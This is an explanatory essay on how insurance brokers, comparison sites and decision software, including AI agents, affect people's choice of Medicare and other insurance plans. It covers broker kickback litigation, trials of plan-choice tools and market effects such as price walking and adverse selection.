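A bad recommendation here can be hard to undo. Federal law gives people a six-month window to buy Medigap regardless of their health, starting when they are 65 or older and enrolled in Medicare's coverage for doctors' services. After that, insurers in most states can usually refuse them or charge them more because of an illness. A healthy 65-year-old who picks Medicare Advantage on a broker's advice may find at 72, after a cancer diagnosis, that no Medigap insurer will take her.

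Insurers can also pay brokers less than the cap, or nothing. Mulcahy asks insurers to tell CMS voluntarily when they intend to pay brokers $0 for a particular plan, citing concerns that several states raised during enrolment for 2026. CMS won't publish the answers. It also doesn't let brokers charge customers to make up the difference. According to a text on the Nebraska Department of Insurance site, people considering Medicare Advantage may not be charged marketing consulting fees. A broker who recommends a plan that pays no commission may therefore work for free. An insurer that no longer wants customers in a plan can withhold commission to discourage brokers from mentioning it, and customers may never learn that the plan exists.

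### Payments on top of commission

Capping commissions won't stop steering if insurers can pay brokers in other ways. In October 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the parent company of Marsh, a very large broker that mainly served businesses. He alleged that Marsh steered clients towards insurers that paid it contingent commissions, the volume bonuses described in the first section, and got other insurers to submit deliberately high bids so that its chosen insurer would appear to win a real contest. In January 2005 the parent company agreed to pay clients $850 million and give up contingent commissions. Several employees of Marsh and of insurers pleaded guilty to related crimes. Many of the clients were companies with their own insurance managers, so experience alone evidently didn't protect them.

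The largest current case concerns Medicare. On 1 May 2025 the US government sued three insurers, Aetna, Humana and Elevance Health (formerly Anthem), and three brokers, eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote. The Department of Justice alleges in *The United States Files False Claims Act Complaint* that the insurers paid the brokers hundreds of millions of dollars in illegal kickbacks from 2016 until at least 2021. The case began when Andrew Shea, a former eHealth employee, filed a whistleblower suit in 2021.

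No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The most useful account of them so far is Chief Judge Denise Casper's ruling, *Memorandum and Order* (2026), in which she refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage, a judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they could plausibly amount to a violation.

According to the government, the insurers labelled the payments as marketing but tied them to enrolments. In one alleged deal, SelectQuote offered to generate 4,210 Humana sales for $742,500, or about $176 each. Aetna allegedly had a programme that paid brokers an extra $150 per sale, and Anthem allegedly considered raising its payment to GoHealth from $250 to $400 per enrolment. When GoHealth described a marketing bonus tied to sales, Humana allegedly replied that "it just all depends how we describe it", because CMS had strict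 rules on pay.

The government also alleges that the brokers reorganised their call centres to favour insurers that paid them. They allegedly had teams of salespeople sell only one insurer's plans, altered bonus schemes, and adjusted call-scoring systems to make calls for a paying insurer look more valuable. In some states, the government claims, brokers switched off sales of rival insurers' plans to increase sales for the one that was paying. If this is true, even a sincere salesperson could have steered customers, because the company had already decided which plans that person would sell. Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Advantage Giants Fail to Escape Broker Kickback Case* (2026) reports that the brokers also allegedly advertised themselves as unbiased and "carrier agnostic".

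The government also accuses Aetna and Humana, but not Elevance, of making payments conditional on brokers limiting enrolment of people under 65 who qualify for Medicare because of a disability. It alleges that brokers avoided these people's calls and disabled online enrolment buttons. This would be a different kind of steering, in which insurers pay to avoid customers they expect to be expensive.

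The defendants deny all the allegations. They call the practices lawful and consistent with CMS regulations in the *Joint Statement* (2026) that the two sides filed in May. eHealth (2026) admits in its formal answer that some of the messages contain the words quoted in the complaint, but denies that the government describes them fairly. SelectQuote (2026) has demanded a jury trial.

Their main legal argument is that CMS let insurers pay brokers for services other than selling. They pointed out that CMS's 2009 guidelines defined marketing as "steering, or attempting to steer" a person towards a plan. But Casper held that this definition did not permit insurers to disguise payments for enrolment as marketing, and that the purpose of the payments mattered more than what the contracts called them.

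In March 2026, Casper let all seven False Claims Act counts proceed and dismissed only a claim of unjust enrichment. In April, the defendants asked her to reconsider one legal issue that affects four of those counts (*Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration*, 2026). In June, the government agreed to the dismissal of Shea's remaining separate claims, including those against another insurer, WellCare (Department of Justice, *Notice of the United States' Consent to Dismissal of Non-Intervened Claims*, 2026).

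By August 2026 the case was in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. Both sides had proposed that fact discovery end in May 2027 and that the main motions for judgment follow in 2028. In their *Reply in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Unseal All Pre-Intervention Filings* (2026), the defendants complain that the government has refused to identify a single payment that was a kickback or a single customer who was harmed.

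The second complaint is less damaging to the government's case than it sounds, because the kickback law requires proof that someone paid to induce referrals to a federally funded health programme, not that anyone got a worse plan. So even a complete win for the government wouldn't establish how many customers lost out or by how much.

### What brokers do well

None of this shows that people would be better off without brokers. A broker who gets an uninsured family to buy a decent policy has probably helped them a lot, even if a slightly better one was available. The commission also pays for work that customers would otherwise do themselves or skip, such as chasing documents and explaining a drug list. NAIFA, a trade association for insurance and financial advisers, argues that people on Medicare depend on this help. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent research gives the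 general argument some support.

In *The Role of Agents and Brokers in the Market for Health Insurance* (2018), Karaca-Mandic, Feldman and Graven studied small US employers, which rarely have anyone on staff who understands health insurance. Firms in areas with more competition among brokers were more likely to offer insurance and paid lower premiums. Such areas may differ in other ways, so broker competition may not explain the whole difference. The finding also concerns competition among brokers rather than the use of brokers in general. This is consistent with the evidence that Indian agents gave better advice to shoppers who mentioned a rival.

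Brokers may also help after the sale, when a customer has to make a claim. They know whom to call, and an insurer may worry that treating a customer badly will lose it the broker's other business. In *Do Independent Agent Insurers Provide Superior Service?*, Barrese, Doerpinghaus and Nelson (1995) found that car insurers selling through independent agents drew fewer complaints than other car insurers. The data are old and complaints are a crude measure of service, but the study does measure something other than price.

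Whether a broker helps a customer depends on what the customer would have done alone. Chalmers and Reuter's *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (2020) examines this for retirement savings, using changes in access to brokers at an Oregon university retirement plan. When brokers were no longer available, the people most likely to have used one turned more to target-date funds, which adjust their mix of investments automatically as the saver ages. The brokers' clients earned significantly lower risk-adjusted returns than matched portfolios based on those funds, partly because of fees. Insurance buyers often have no comparably good default, and many choose badly alone, so brokers might compare better in insurance.

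Fraud is a separate problem from steering. The federal government froze registration of new brokers on the health insurance marketplaces to combat fraud. A federal judge lifted the freeze in November 2026, agreeing with brokers that it would cause them irreparable harm (Hughes, 2026, *Judge sides with ACA brokers, lifts moratorium on new registrations*).

### Advisers who sell nothing

Americans on Medicare can also get free advice from State Health Insurance Assistance Programs (SHIPs), which use federal grants to provide counsellors in every state. Many counsellors are volunteers, and none earn commission, so a and b are both zero. A counsellor who cares at all about the customer will therefore recommend whichever plan seems more suitable. Counsellors can discuss Medicare Advantage, Medigap and drug plans from any insurer.

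Counsellors can still be wrong about which plan is more suitable. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested two sources of advice other than SHIP counsellors on the new Medicare drug plans. Its staff made 500 calls to Medicare's helpline and found that about two-thirds of the answers were accurate and complete. When they called the helplines of large drug plan insurers, only about one-third were. The GAO asked the two groups different questions, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of commercial ties. But the Medicare results do show that people with nothing to sell can get a lot wrong, at least in the first months of a complicated programme.

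Salaried staff can also raise enrolment, without commissions. In *Personalized Telephone Outreach Increased Health Insurance Take-Up*, Myerson and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial at California's insurance marketplace, in which staff phoned people who had applied but not yet chosen a plan. The calls raised enrolment by 2.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 22.5%.

Money is the main constraint on SHIPs. They received about $55 million in federal funding in 2023, less than a dollar for each person on Medicare. A Medicare Advantage sale may bring in $725, so a broker can spend two hours with a customer. A SHIP with a few volunteers and a waiting list during autumn enrolment often can't, and it is even less able to call everyone back a year later to check whether their plan is still a good one.

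## Can software pick better plans when nobody pays it to favour one?

Software with no commercial ties can help people choose cheaper insurance, but average savings in trials have been modest. It works badly when it has the wrong information, and the people who would gain most are often the least likely to use it.

### How a tool ranks plans

Picwell is a decision tool that a large private Medicare marketplace built into its brokers' software for the 2017 enrolment season. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Managing Intelligence*. All of them own stakes in the company that makes Picwell.

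The tool starts by predicting how much care the customer will need. The broker enters the customer's age, sex, location and regular medicines, and a machine learning model matches the customer to a group of similar people. The model learned to do this from two years of claims by about 1.2 million Medicare Advantage members.

Picwell then applies each plan's rules (its deductible, coinsurance, drug list and out-of-pocket maximum) to the bills of everyone in that group. If the group had 500 people, it would work out what each of them would have paid out of pocket under each plan. The average of the 500 results for a plan is the customer's expected out-of-pocket cost, and adding the yearly premium gives the expected total. Because Picwell applies the rules before averaging, it avoids the averaging mistake described in the first section.

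The next step is to adjust for risk, since two plans with the same average cost can have very different bad years. Picwell uses a standard formula from economics, which in terms of costs is:

adjusted cost = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × total cost))

The number γ measures how much the customer dislikes risk, and a higher γ gives expensive years more weight. Picwell set it at 0.0004. Someone with that γ would pay about $550 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $1,000, while someone with a γ of 0.0001 would pay about $512. This table applies both values to the two invented plans from the first section.

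| | Low-premium plan | High-premium plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | $6,560 | $7,000 |
| Adjusted cost, γ = 0.0001 | $6,895 | $7,044 |
| Adjusted cost, γ = 0.0004 | $7,973 | $7,204 |

The low-premium plan is cheaper on average and still ranks first for someone who is only slightly cautious, but at Picwell's value of γ the high-premium plan ranks first by $769. Picwell normally sets γ from the customer's answers to questions about risk, but this marketplace didn't allow those questions, so every customer got the same value. A customer with plenty of savings could therefore have been shown the wrong plan first even if the arithmetic was right.

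Finally, the tool converts each plan's adjusted cost into a score out of 100 and colours scores of 90 or more green. The score doesn't account for which doctors are in the plan's network. Brokers had to look those up separately, and a plan that excluded the customer's cardiologist could still be green. Picwell also compared plans only within each type. It could rank Medicare Advantage plans but couldn't show whether the customer would be better off with Medigap and a drug plan, partly because Medicare's marketing rules limit such recommendations.

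Tools for choosing drug plans are simpler. They usually price a full year of the customer's current medicines under each plan. The estimate is accurate if the prescriptions stay the same, but it leaves out any medicine the customer starts taking later.

### Do people choose better with it?

One way to help people choose a plan is to compare the options for them and send them the result. Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Comparison Friction*, using a late 2006 experiment on 406 people with Medicare drug plans, all patients of a Wisconsin hospital system. A randomly chosen group got a letter with the predicted cost of their current plan, the name of the cheapest plan and the amount they could save by switching. The comparison group got the address of Medicare's website, where they could look up the same information for free.

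Of the people who got the personalised letter, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the comparison group. Predicted costs fell by an average of $103 a year, or about 5%, counting those who ignored the letter. That is a good result for a letter, but people in the trial could have cut their costs by an average of 30% by moving to the cheapest plan, so they missed most of the possible savings.

The tool's predictions were rough. People's actual costs in 2007 averaged $354 more than predicted for the plan they chose, and for one person in ten they were at least $1,872 more. These errors matter less for choosing a plan than their size suggests, because a new illness raises costs under every plan and may not change which is cheapest. Kling and colleagues estimate that the letter reduced actual costs by $137, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that people spent less.

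A recommendation can affect people's choice of plan more than cost information alone. *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 1,185 older patients of a Californian medical group who were choosing drug plans for 2017. Some could use a website that listed each plan's predicted total cost for them and its official quality rating out of five stars. Others could use a version that also gave each plan a score and labelled the top three as recommended. A control group got links to public resources.

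In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Access to the website with scores raised that share by 8 percentage points, and expected costs fell by $94 more than in the control group. Access to the version without scores raised switching by only 1 point and had about half the effect on costs, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. People with access to the scores were more likely to spend over an hour choosing, but they were also more satisfied with the process.

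The score only combined the cost and the star rating, which were already on the page, yet it seems to have changed how much people valued the stars. People who saw only costs and ratings chose as if an extra star was worth $740, and with the scores this fell by $257. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that algorithmic advice can change people's preferences as well as inform them. This could help someone who has no idea how much a star should matter, but it also gives whoever designs the score a lot of influence.

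A trial among school employees in Oregon was less encouraging. Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets*, randomised which school districts got access to a tool for comparing health plans. In the first year, only 8% of eligible employees used it. In the second year, everyone had to enrol again through a website that linked directly to the tool, but only 36% of those with access reached a recommendation. A third of those who did chose the recommended plan, and most of them would probably have chosen it anyway. Employees with access missed out on $50 to $100 less in savings than those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

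### Software for brokers

Picwell's marketplace avoided the problem of low use by requiring its brokers to run the tool for every customer. It is also an unusually good setting for testing ability, because it assigned customers to brokers at random and paid brokers by the hour, plus a bonus per enrolment that was the same for every Medicare Advantage plan. In the previous section's inequality, a − b was therefore zero among those plans.

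The brokers still did badly without the software. In 2015, when few of them used it, the average Medicare Advantage customer got a plan that cost $1,260 a year more than the best financial option. That extra amount was 30% of the customer's total costs. Customers and brokers together gave a dollar of premium six to seven times as much weight as a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost. People make a similar mistake when they choose Medicare drug plans on their own.

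By 2017 the two weights were almost equal. Gruber and colleagues estimate that choices that year were $278 better on average than if people had weighed the plans' features as they did in 2015. Calls also got about 20% shorter. Before the tool arrived, customers of the worst fifth of brokers missed out on twice as much in savings as customers of the best fifth. The worst brokers improved a lot with the tool, while the best hardly changed.

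The brokers still used their own judgment, giving as much weight as before to the breadth of a plan's network, which the score left out. They put less weight on brand when insurers offered similar products, but many customers continued to choose Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own network of doctors and hospitals. It makes sense for the software to do the calculations while the broker finds out which doctors the customer wants to keep.

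Customers seem to have liked the plans the tool recommended. Those who chose a different plan were more than twice as likely to leave it the following year. The two groups may have been different kinds of people, but customers were randomly assigned to brokers, which allows a fairer comparison. Some brokers' customers ended up in higher-scoring plans than others', and a three-point increase in a broker's average score made customers 7 percentage points less likely to switch the next year.

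The marketplace gave the tool to all its brokers at once, so the study's main comparison is between 2015 and 2017, and other changes could explain part of the improvement. Brokers got extra training, and fewer than half of those working in 2017 had been there in 2015. But the results were similar among brokers who worked in both years, and other people in the same markets didn't shift towards better plans. The authors' stakes in Picwell are another reason to want an independent replication.

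### When the information is wrong

The Oregon tool often recommended the wrong plan. Abaluck and Gruber built a more detailed cost calculator and estimated that 61% of the people who got a recommendation could have paid less in another plan. One reason was that employees had to enter their employer's premium contribution, and many got it wrong. The tool also allowed only one copayment amount per plan, although plans charged different amounts for different services.

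People seemed to notice how good the tool's recommendations were. A recommendation raised the chance that someone would choose a plan by 17 percentage points when the better calculator also rated that plan the cheapest, but by only 4 points when the plan was one of the worst. Employees with access to the tool were still missing out on an average of $1,223 in savings. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that perfect recommendations would have cut this by only $212, because so many people never saw or followed them.

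Insurers don't pay Medicare's comparison website, Plan Finder, for high rankings, but it has still had serious problems. According to GAO's *Medicare Plan Finder* (2019), about three-quarters of the officials it surveyed who help people choose cover said people struggled with the site. They and others described it as hard to navigate, full of complex terms and lacking the information needed to compare plans.

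A redesign created a new problem because the site listed the plan with the lowest premium first. PBS's *New Medicare prescription plan finder could steer seniors to costlier care* describes a case in which re-sorting the list by total cost revealed a plan about $5,800 a year cheaper than the one originally listed first. The site could also show plans that didn't cover all of a person's medicines.

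In 2025 CMS added information to the Medicare plan finder about which doctors are in each Medicare Advantage plan's network. *Directory errors reported in Medicare plan finder*, from Becker's, says the Washington Post found duplicate addresses and contradictory information about whether doctors were in a network soon after enrolment opened that October. AARP reports that the government replied that its commercial data were at least as accurate as what insurers typically supply. That may be true, but it is a low standard if insurers' own directories are poor.

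CMS had warned in *New Special Election Period for Incorrect Provider Information in Medicare Plan Finder* that some of the provider information might be wrong, especially in the first year. People who had relied on incorrect information could change plans during 2026 by calling Medicare's helpline, if they discovered the mistake within three months. The Senate Budget Committee published a letter asking why CMS told insurers about this right but, according to press reports, did not tell the people who had it.

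Search results can mislead people even when the data is correct. KFF's *Is Medicare's New Provider Search Tool a Step in the Right Direction?* points out that Plan Finder reports "No providers found" when someone searches for a doctor who isn't in any local Medicare Advantage plan. The message doesn't mention that the person could probably keep that doctor by choosing the government's own Medicare cover instead, which most doctors take.

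These problems affect many people this enrolment season. The average person on Medicare has 35 plans to choose from for 2027, down from 39, according to MarketWatch's *Millions of Americans will have fewer options during Medicare open enrollment* (2026). Several insurers have left markets or cut back, and 181 counties will have no Medicare Advantage plan, up from 67. Millions of people therefore need new cover.

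### What language models add

Older tools require users to fill in forms and choose a sort order, while a language model can work from a rambling description of someone's health and finances. It can run a cost calculator like Picwell's or write one, so its skill at arithmetic matters less than whether it collects the right facts and uses all of them.

Language models vary widely in how well they answer questions about insurance. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 14,430 questions about insurance in China, covering law, claims, product comparison and actuarial science (the mathematics of pricing risk). On the actuarial questions, most models scored below 40 out of 100. GPT-4o scored just under 30, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the low scores are poor evidence of what an agent can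 do now. A model could also pass an exam on insurance theory and still fail to ask a customer relevant questions, such as whether they take insulin.

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) provides more recent evidence about whether models use everything they know about a client, although it covers investment advice and applies to insurance only by analogy. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 advised 1,000 made-up clients on how to divide their money among 20 investment products. The clients' ages, incomes, savings and other traits varied almost independently of one another. To estimate how much each trait mattered, Ross and Lo fitted simple statistical models that predicted the advice from the traits.

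Concentration here is the sum of the squares of each trait's share of the predictive weight. It would be 0.1 if ten traits mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's advice on shares, it was 0.78. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight, and income had very little. The largest version of GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Web search led to more diversified portfolios, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations more similar across clients.

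High concentration isn't proof of bad advice, because no one knows the ideal portfolio for each client and risk tolerance should matter a lot. The weights also depend on how widely each trait varied among the made-up clients. But the result is a reason to worry about insurance advice. If a customer says "I hate surprise bills", an agent might focus on that remark and recommend the lowest deductible without checking the price, and so choose a dominated plan.

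Insurance advice is easier to test than investment advice because some insurance menus include a dominated plan. A researcher could give an agent the same menu several times, changing one fact about the customer each time, such as a medicine, a doctor or their savings, and check that the recommendation changes only when it should. They could also leave out an important fact and see whether the agent asks for it.

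None of these studies is a randomised trial of language-model agents on real insurance choices. Neither Zhou and colleagues' benchmark nor Ross and Lo's experiment involved people buying insurance, and the trials in Wisconsin, California and Oregon tested older kinds of software. The studies make it plausible that a well-built agent would help, since it could run the same calculations and explain them better, but they can't show how much people would save or how often they would follow its advice.

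### Getting the right records

An agent needs to know the customer's medicines, their doctors and what they would pay in premiums after any employer contribution. Asking customers for all this is slow and leads to mistakes, as it did in Oregon. In California, the medical group automatically loaded each patient's list of medicines into the website from their medical records, and patients could correct it. Some pharmacies offered something similar in 2006. Kling and colleagues describe a chain whose customers could use a code to load their medicines into a comparison tool.

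An agent usually needs the customer's permission to read their health records, and the doctor, pharmacy or insurer that holds the records has to provide them in a usable form. US privacy law gives patients a right to copies of their medical and claims records, so a determined customer can generally get them, but an agent would ideally have a direct connection that stays up to date. Reading the records once is enough to choose a plan, but checking the plan again at every renewal would require continuing access, which would give a company a lot of sensitive information.

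A full claims history may not always be worth collecting. Picwell's model used age, sex, location and a list of medicines, and estimated what was missing from other people's claims. The list of medicines is informative, since someone who takes insulin almost certainly has diabetes. But it doesn't show a planned knee operation, so the agent should ask about planned operations.

Customers can't supply an accurate list of the doctors in a plan's network, because only the insurers and doctors have that information. A new federal rule, which the Medicare Rights Center welcomed, requires Medicare Advantage insurers to send their directories to CMS in a standard format, update them within 30 days of learning of a change and confirm their accuracy at least once a year. This should help AI agents as well as Plan Finder. But a directory can still comply when it is a month out of date, or longer if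 the insurer doesn't learn of a change promptly. CMS tells people to check with the doctor's office before they enrol, and an AI agent should at least remind them to.

### Who gets the help

Most people don't look for this kind of help. In a national survey that Kling and colleagues commissioned in 2007, only 18% of people with Medicare drug plans had looked at a personalised comparison, although Medicare offered one for free.

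The Californian trial gives the best evidence on who seeks out software. The researchers invited 29,451 people and offered a $50 gift certificate for taking part, and 1,185 (4%) signed up. They tended to be younger, richer and more comfortable with technology than the people who didn't, even though the trial took place in one of the wealthiest and most technologically minded parts of the US. About a fifth of the participants with access to the tool never opened it. Apart from any effect of the tool itself, those who opened it were 17 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't, so it mainly attracted people who were already shopping around.

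Bundorf and colleagues also used the results to predict how each of the 29,451 people would have responded to the tool. The predicted effect on switching was 3 to 4 percentage points larger for people who stayed out of the trial than for those who joined. It was greatest for people who were older, female or non-white, and especially those who rarely used their online medical records. These predictions are rough, and the trial was too small to rule out that the tool would have helped everyone equally. But they fit the Dutch evidence that people with less education make worse choices, and they suggest that an agent people have to find for themselves could widen the gap in how well people choose.

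People with less education can benefit when the help comes to them. In Wisconsin, the letter saved people without a college degree an average of $129, more than it saved graduates. It also saved people who rated their plan good or better an average of $74, though they had little reason to look for another. An employer or Medicare could likewise use an agent to run the comparison for everyone each autumn. Brokers can also reach people who would never use the software themselves, as Picwell's marketplace did with everyone who called to enrol.

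## What happens to prices when many people choose with software?

The trials of decision tools measured what people saved while insurers' prices stayed the same. Fixed prices are a reasonable assumption for a trial of 406 patients in Wisconsin, but if millions of people let software choose their insurance, insurers will change their prices and policies in response. Other customers may then pay for some of what one user saves, and some of the savings may disappear once everybody has the same software.

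### Online comparison and life insurance

US term life insurance is the best precedent for a widespread gain. Websites that compared its prices mostly started in 1996 and gave ordinary shoppers information that only brokers had before. Brown and Goolsbee (2000), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, matched the prices of almost 11,000 policies to survey data on how quickly people of different ages, states and occupations went online. Prices fell fastest for the groups that took up the internet fastest. They estimate that the growth of the internet from 1995 to 1997 cut term life prices by 8% to 15%, worth $115 million to $215 million a year to buyers.

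The sites didn't cover whole life insurance, and its prices showed no link with internet use. Before the sites existed, term life prices showed no link either. Early internet users therefore probably weren't getting cheaper insurance for some unrelated reason, such as better health. The data didn't identify the insurers, though, so some buyers may have saved money by moving to a company with worse service.

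In the theory Brown and Goolsbee use, some customers can see every price and the rest have to spend time or money on each quote. As the first group grows, insurers lower their prices, and even people who never compare pay less on average. The gaps between insurers' prices should widen at first and narrow later, which is what happened. But people who don't compare benefit only if insurers have to offer both groups the same price.

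### New customers and loyal ones

Many UK car and home insurers offered new customers a low price and then raised it each year for those who renewed, a practice called price walking.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy costs an insurer £300 a year to provide. The insurer charges new customers £250 and renewing customers £350, and has equal numbers of each, so it breaks even. A loyal customer whose AI agent starts switching her to a new insurer every year saves £100. If every customer does the same, they all pay the new customer's price and the insurer loses £50 on each, so it has to raise that price to £300 to break even. Formerly loyal customers then save only £50, people who always switched pay £50 more, and the average saving is zero.

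In January 2022, the FCA banned price walking, so insurers can no longer charge a renewing car or home customer more than an equivalent new one. FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) compared prices before and after the ban in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. In their home insurance sample, new customers' average price rose from £177 to £222, while existing customers paid £272 in both periods. The gap nearly halved because new customers lost their discounts, although inflation was high, so existing customers' prices fell in real terms.

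To separate the ban's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared policies that had a lot of price walking before the ban with those that had little. They estimated that the ban lowered car premiums by £6.63 per policy, or about 1.5%, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. They found no significant effect on home premiums. So the ban seems to have moved money between customers much more than it lowered the average price. They couldn't tell whether the customers who gained were vulnerable or were too well off to bother shopping around.

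AI agents that shopped around for everyone at each renewal would push prices in the same direction as the ban. Where insurers can still charge loyal customers more, the first people to use agents will get discounts that other customers pay for, and those discounts will shrink as more people use agents.

### The price of being listed

Comparison also costs money. Comparison sites typically earned 10% to 13% of the average car premium and about 13% to 16% of the average home premium, according to a summary of the CMA's findings by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). On a £500 car policy, that is £50 to £65. An agent that used such a site to move its user to a new insurer every year would trigger a new commission each time, and premiums have to cover those commissions.

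Competition between sites should keep commissions down, but a site can weaken that competition through its contracts. Suppose an insurer wants £300 for a home policy after commission. One site charges it £45 and a smaller rival charges £25, so the insurer can list the policy at £345 on the first site and £325 on the second. If the larger site's contract forbids the insurer from offering a lower price anywhere else, the policy will cost at least £345 on both sites, and the rival can't attract shoppers by charging insurers less.

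Compare the Market, the largest UK comparison site, had clauses like this with 32 home insurers. The CMA fined it £17.9 million for them in 2020, but Compare the Market won its appeal in August 2022. The Competition Appeal Tribunal held that the CMA had defined the market wrongly and had no reliable evidence that the clauses affected premiums or commissions. The economic argument is still sensible, but nobody has shown that these clauses made home insurance more expensive.

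The ruling doesn't make such clauses safe to use now, because it concerned conduct from before 2022. That year, new UK rules listed these clauses as "hardcore" restrictions, so contracts containing them lose an automatic exemption from competition law. Clifford Chance's *CMA's wide most favoured nation decision overturned* (2022) suggests the ruling casts doubt on that listing, but Le Strat, in *Reconciling the CAT's recent judgment on Compare the Market*, warns businesses not to treat the ruling as permission. The provider of a popular AI agent would have the same reason as a comparison site to want these clauses, and would face the same legal risk in the UK.

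### Cheaper policies that cover less

An insurer can also move up a price ranking by removing cover. James Daley, who runs the consumer group Fairer Finance, told the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee in June 2026 that an insurer has to be among the top five brands on a comparison site to sell there (transcript, *The regulation of the consumer insurance market*, 2026). To stay competitive, insurers cut cover and raise the excess, the UK term for a deductible. Some car policies no longer cover windscreens, which have become more expensive to repair because many now contain electronics.

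Daley said comparison sites do little about this because with every extra question, fewer people finish and earn them a commission. He also said insurers had learned to game the sites' star ratings for quality. His company publishes competing ratings, so he isn't neutral, but Compare the Market has since replaced the star ratings on its car and home pages with stricter ones.

Which?'s *Top exclusions to watch out for when buying cheaper home insurance* reports a search on Compare the Market for cover on a terraced house in south London. The five cheapest policies were all budget versions, costing from £562 to £746. The brand selling the cheapest one also offered a £787 policy that included accidental damage, legal assistance and home emergency cover. Some people would reasonably choose the brand's cheaper policy and save £225, but someone considering the fourth or fifth result would probably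 want to know about the fuller one.

It is less clear how common this is across the market. Go.Compare, another comparison site, reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the ban on price walking. Insurers may have introduced them to win new customers cheaply without cutting the price of their existing policies, or to serve households short of money. Chan and colleagues found almost no change in how often policies included common features such as windscreen cover, although the compulsory excess on car policies rose. A quarter of the insurers in their sample didn't sell essentials policies, so the sample could easily have missed the trend. Fairer Finance called it "strange" that the FCA had tried to distance itself from the idea that its ban sped up the cuts in cover.

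An AI agent could make it less profitable for insurers to strip out cover if it reads the full policy and asks whether the customer parks on the street or has an expensive bicycle. It won't help much if it only repeats a comparison site's price ranking.

### When better choices make generous plans more expensive

In health insurance, good individual choices can drive up prices through adverse selection, even if insurers do nothing clever.

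Suppose four people can choose between a basic plan and a generous one, and the insurer can't charge sicker people more. The generous plan's extra premium equals the average cost of the extra cover among its buyers. Each person values that cover at $100 more than it costs the insurer to provide it to them, because it protects them from risk. At first, all four are in the generous plan out of habit, so the extra premium is their average cost, $800.

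| Person | Cost of extra cover | Value to the person | Net gain when all four have it | Net gain after everyone chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $200 | $300 | −$500 | $0 |
| Ben | $600 | $700 | −$100 | $0 |
| Cara | $1,000 | $1,100 | $300 | $0 |
| Dev | $1,400 | $1,500 | $700 | $100 |
| Total | | | $400 | $100 |

If only Ana gets an AI agent, it tells her to leave, and she is $500 better off. The average cost of the remaining three is $1,000, so each pays $200 more.

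If all four get agents, Ana and Ben leave at once. The extra premium rises to $1,200, which is more than the cover is worth to Cara, so she leaves too. Dev is left paying $1,400. Every agent gives its user good advice given the prices at the time, yet the group's total gain falls from $400 to $100, and the sickest two people lose the most.

Handel simulated this for the large firm where he had measured inertia. He reduced inertia by three-quarters, let employees choose again and allowed premiums to adjust. Employees chose better at any given set of prices, but he reports in his LSE summary that adverse selection increased substantially and left consumers worse off overall.

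Better information doesn't always have this effect. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2018), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, work out when it helps. They divide what person i will pay for more generous cover into three parts:

wᵢ = sᵢ + cᵢ + fᵢ

Here s is the value of protection from risk ($100 for everyone in the example), c is the expected cost to the insurer, and f is the effect of mistakes or missing information. Ana paid $800 for cover worth $300 to her, so her f was at least $500. Good advice brings f towards zero.

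If f is mostly positive, people are buying more cover than they would if they understood it, and advice leads some of them to leave the generous plan. If f is mostly negative, advice brings more people into the plan. The effect also depends on whether people differ more in how much they value protection (s) or in how much they cost the insurer (c). If all four people in the example cost the insurer $800, nobody's departure would change the premium, and better choices could only help. Advice does the most harm when costs vary widely and people value protection about equally.

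Handel and colleagues then applied the model to a firm with over 35,000 employees, using claims records and a survey of what employees knew about their plans. Mistakes raised the amount employees would pay for the generous plan by an average of $1,787. Employees' costs varied widely and the plan's extra risk protection was worth little to them, so the firm was close to the model's worst case for correcting mistakes. In the simulation, 85% of employees chose the generous plan when their mistakes were left in, and 9% did when all mistakes were removed. Without mistakes, employees got 15% of the benefit that the best possible allocation would have given them.

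Risk adjustment can prevent much of this damage. It moves money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones, so that a plan's premium depends less on who joins it. In the four-person example, each person could pay $200 into a fund that compensates the generous plan for its costlier members. The extra premium then stays at $800 after Ana and Ben leave, Cara and Dev keep their coverage, and the total gain is $200. In the simulation without mistakes, fully effective risk adjustment raised the generous plan's share from 9% to 63.5%. Employees as a group were still slightly worse off than at the start, but fewer of them were overpaying by large amounts.

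These results support risk adjustment but give little reason to keep people confused. Ana was unknowingly losing $500 a year to subsidise other people's insurance, and the researchers' measure of welfare counts only the total, not who pays. The simulation also removed every mistake at once, whereas real tools have changed only a minority of choices. US government health insurance marketplaces, Medicare Advantage and Part D already have risk adjustment, so the danger is probably greater at employers that set premiums from each plan's average cost. It should be smaller in car and home insurance, where insurers can charge riskier customers more.

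### How insurers are responding to AI agents

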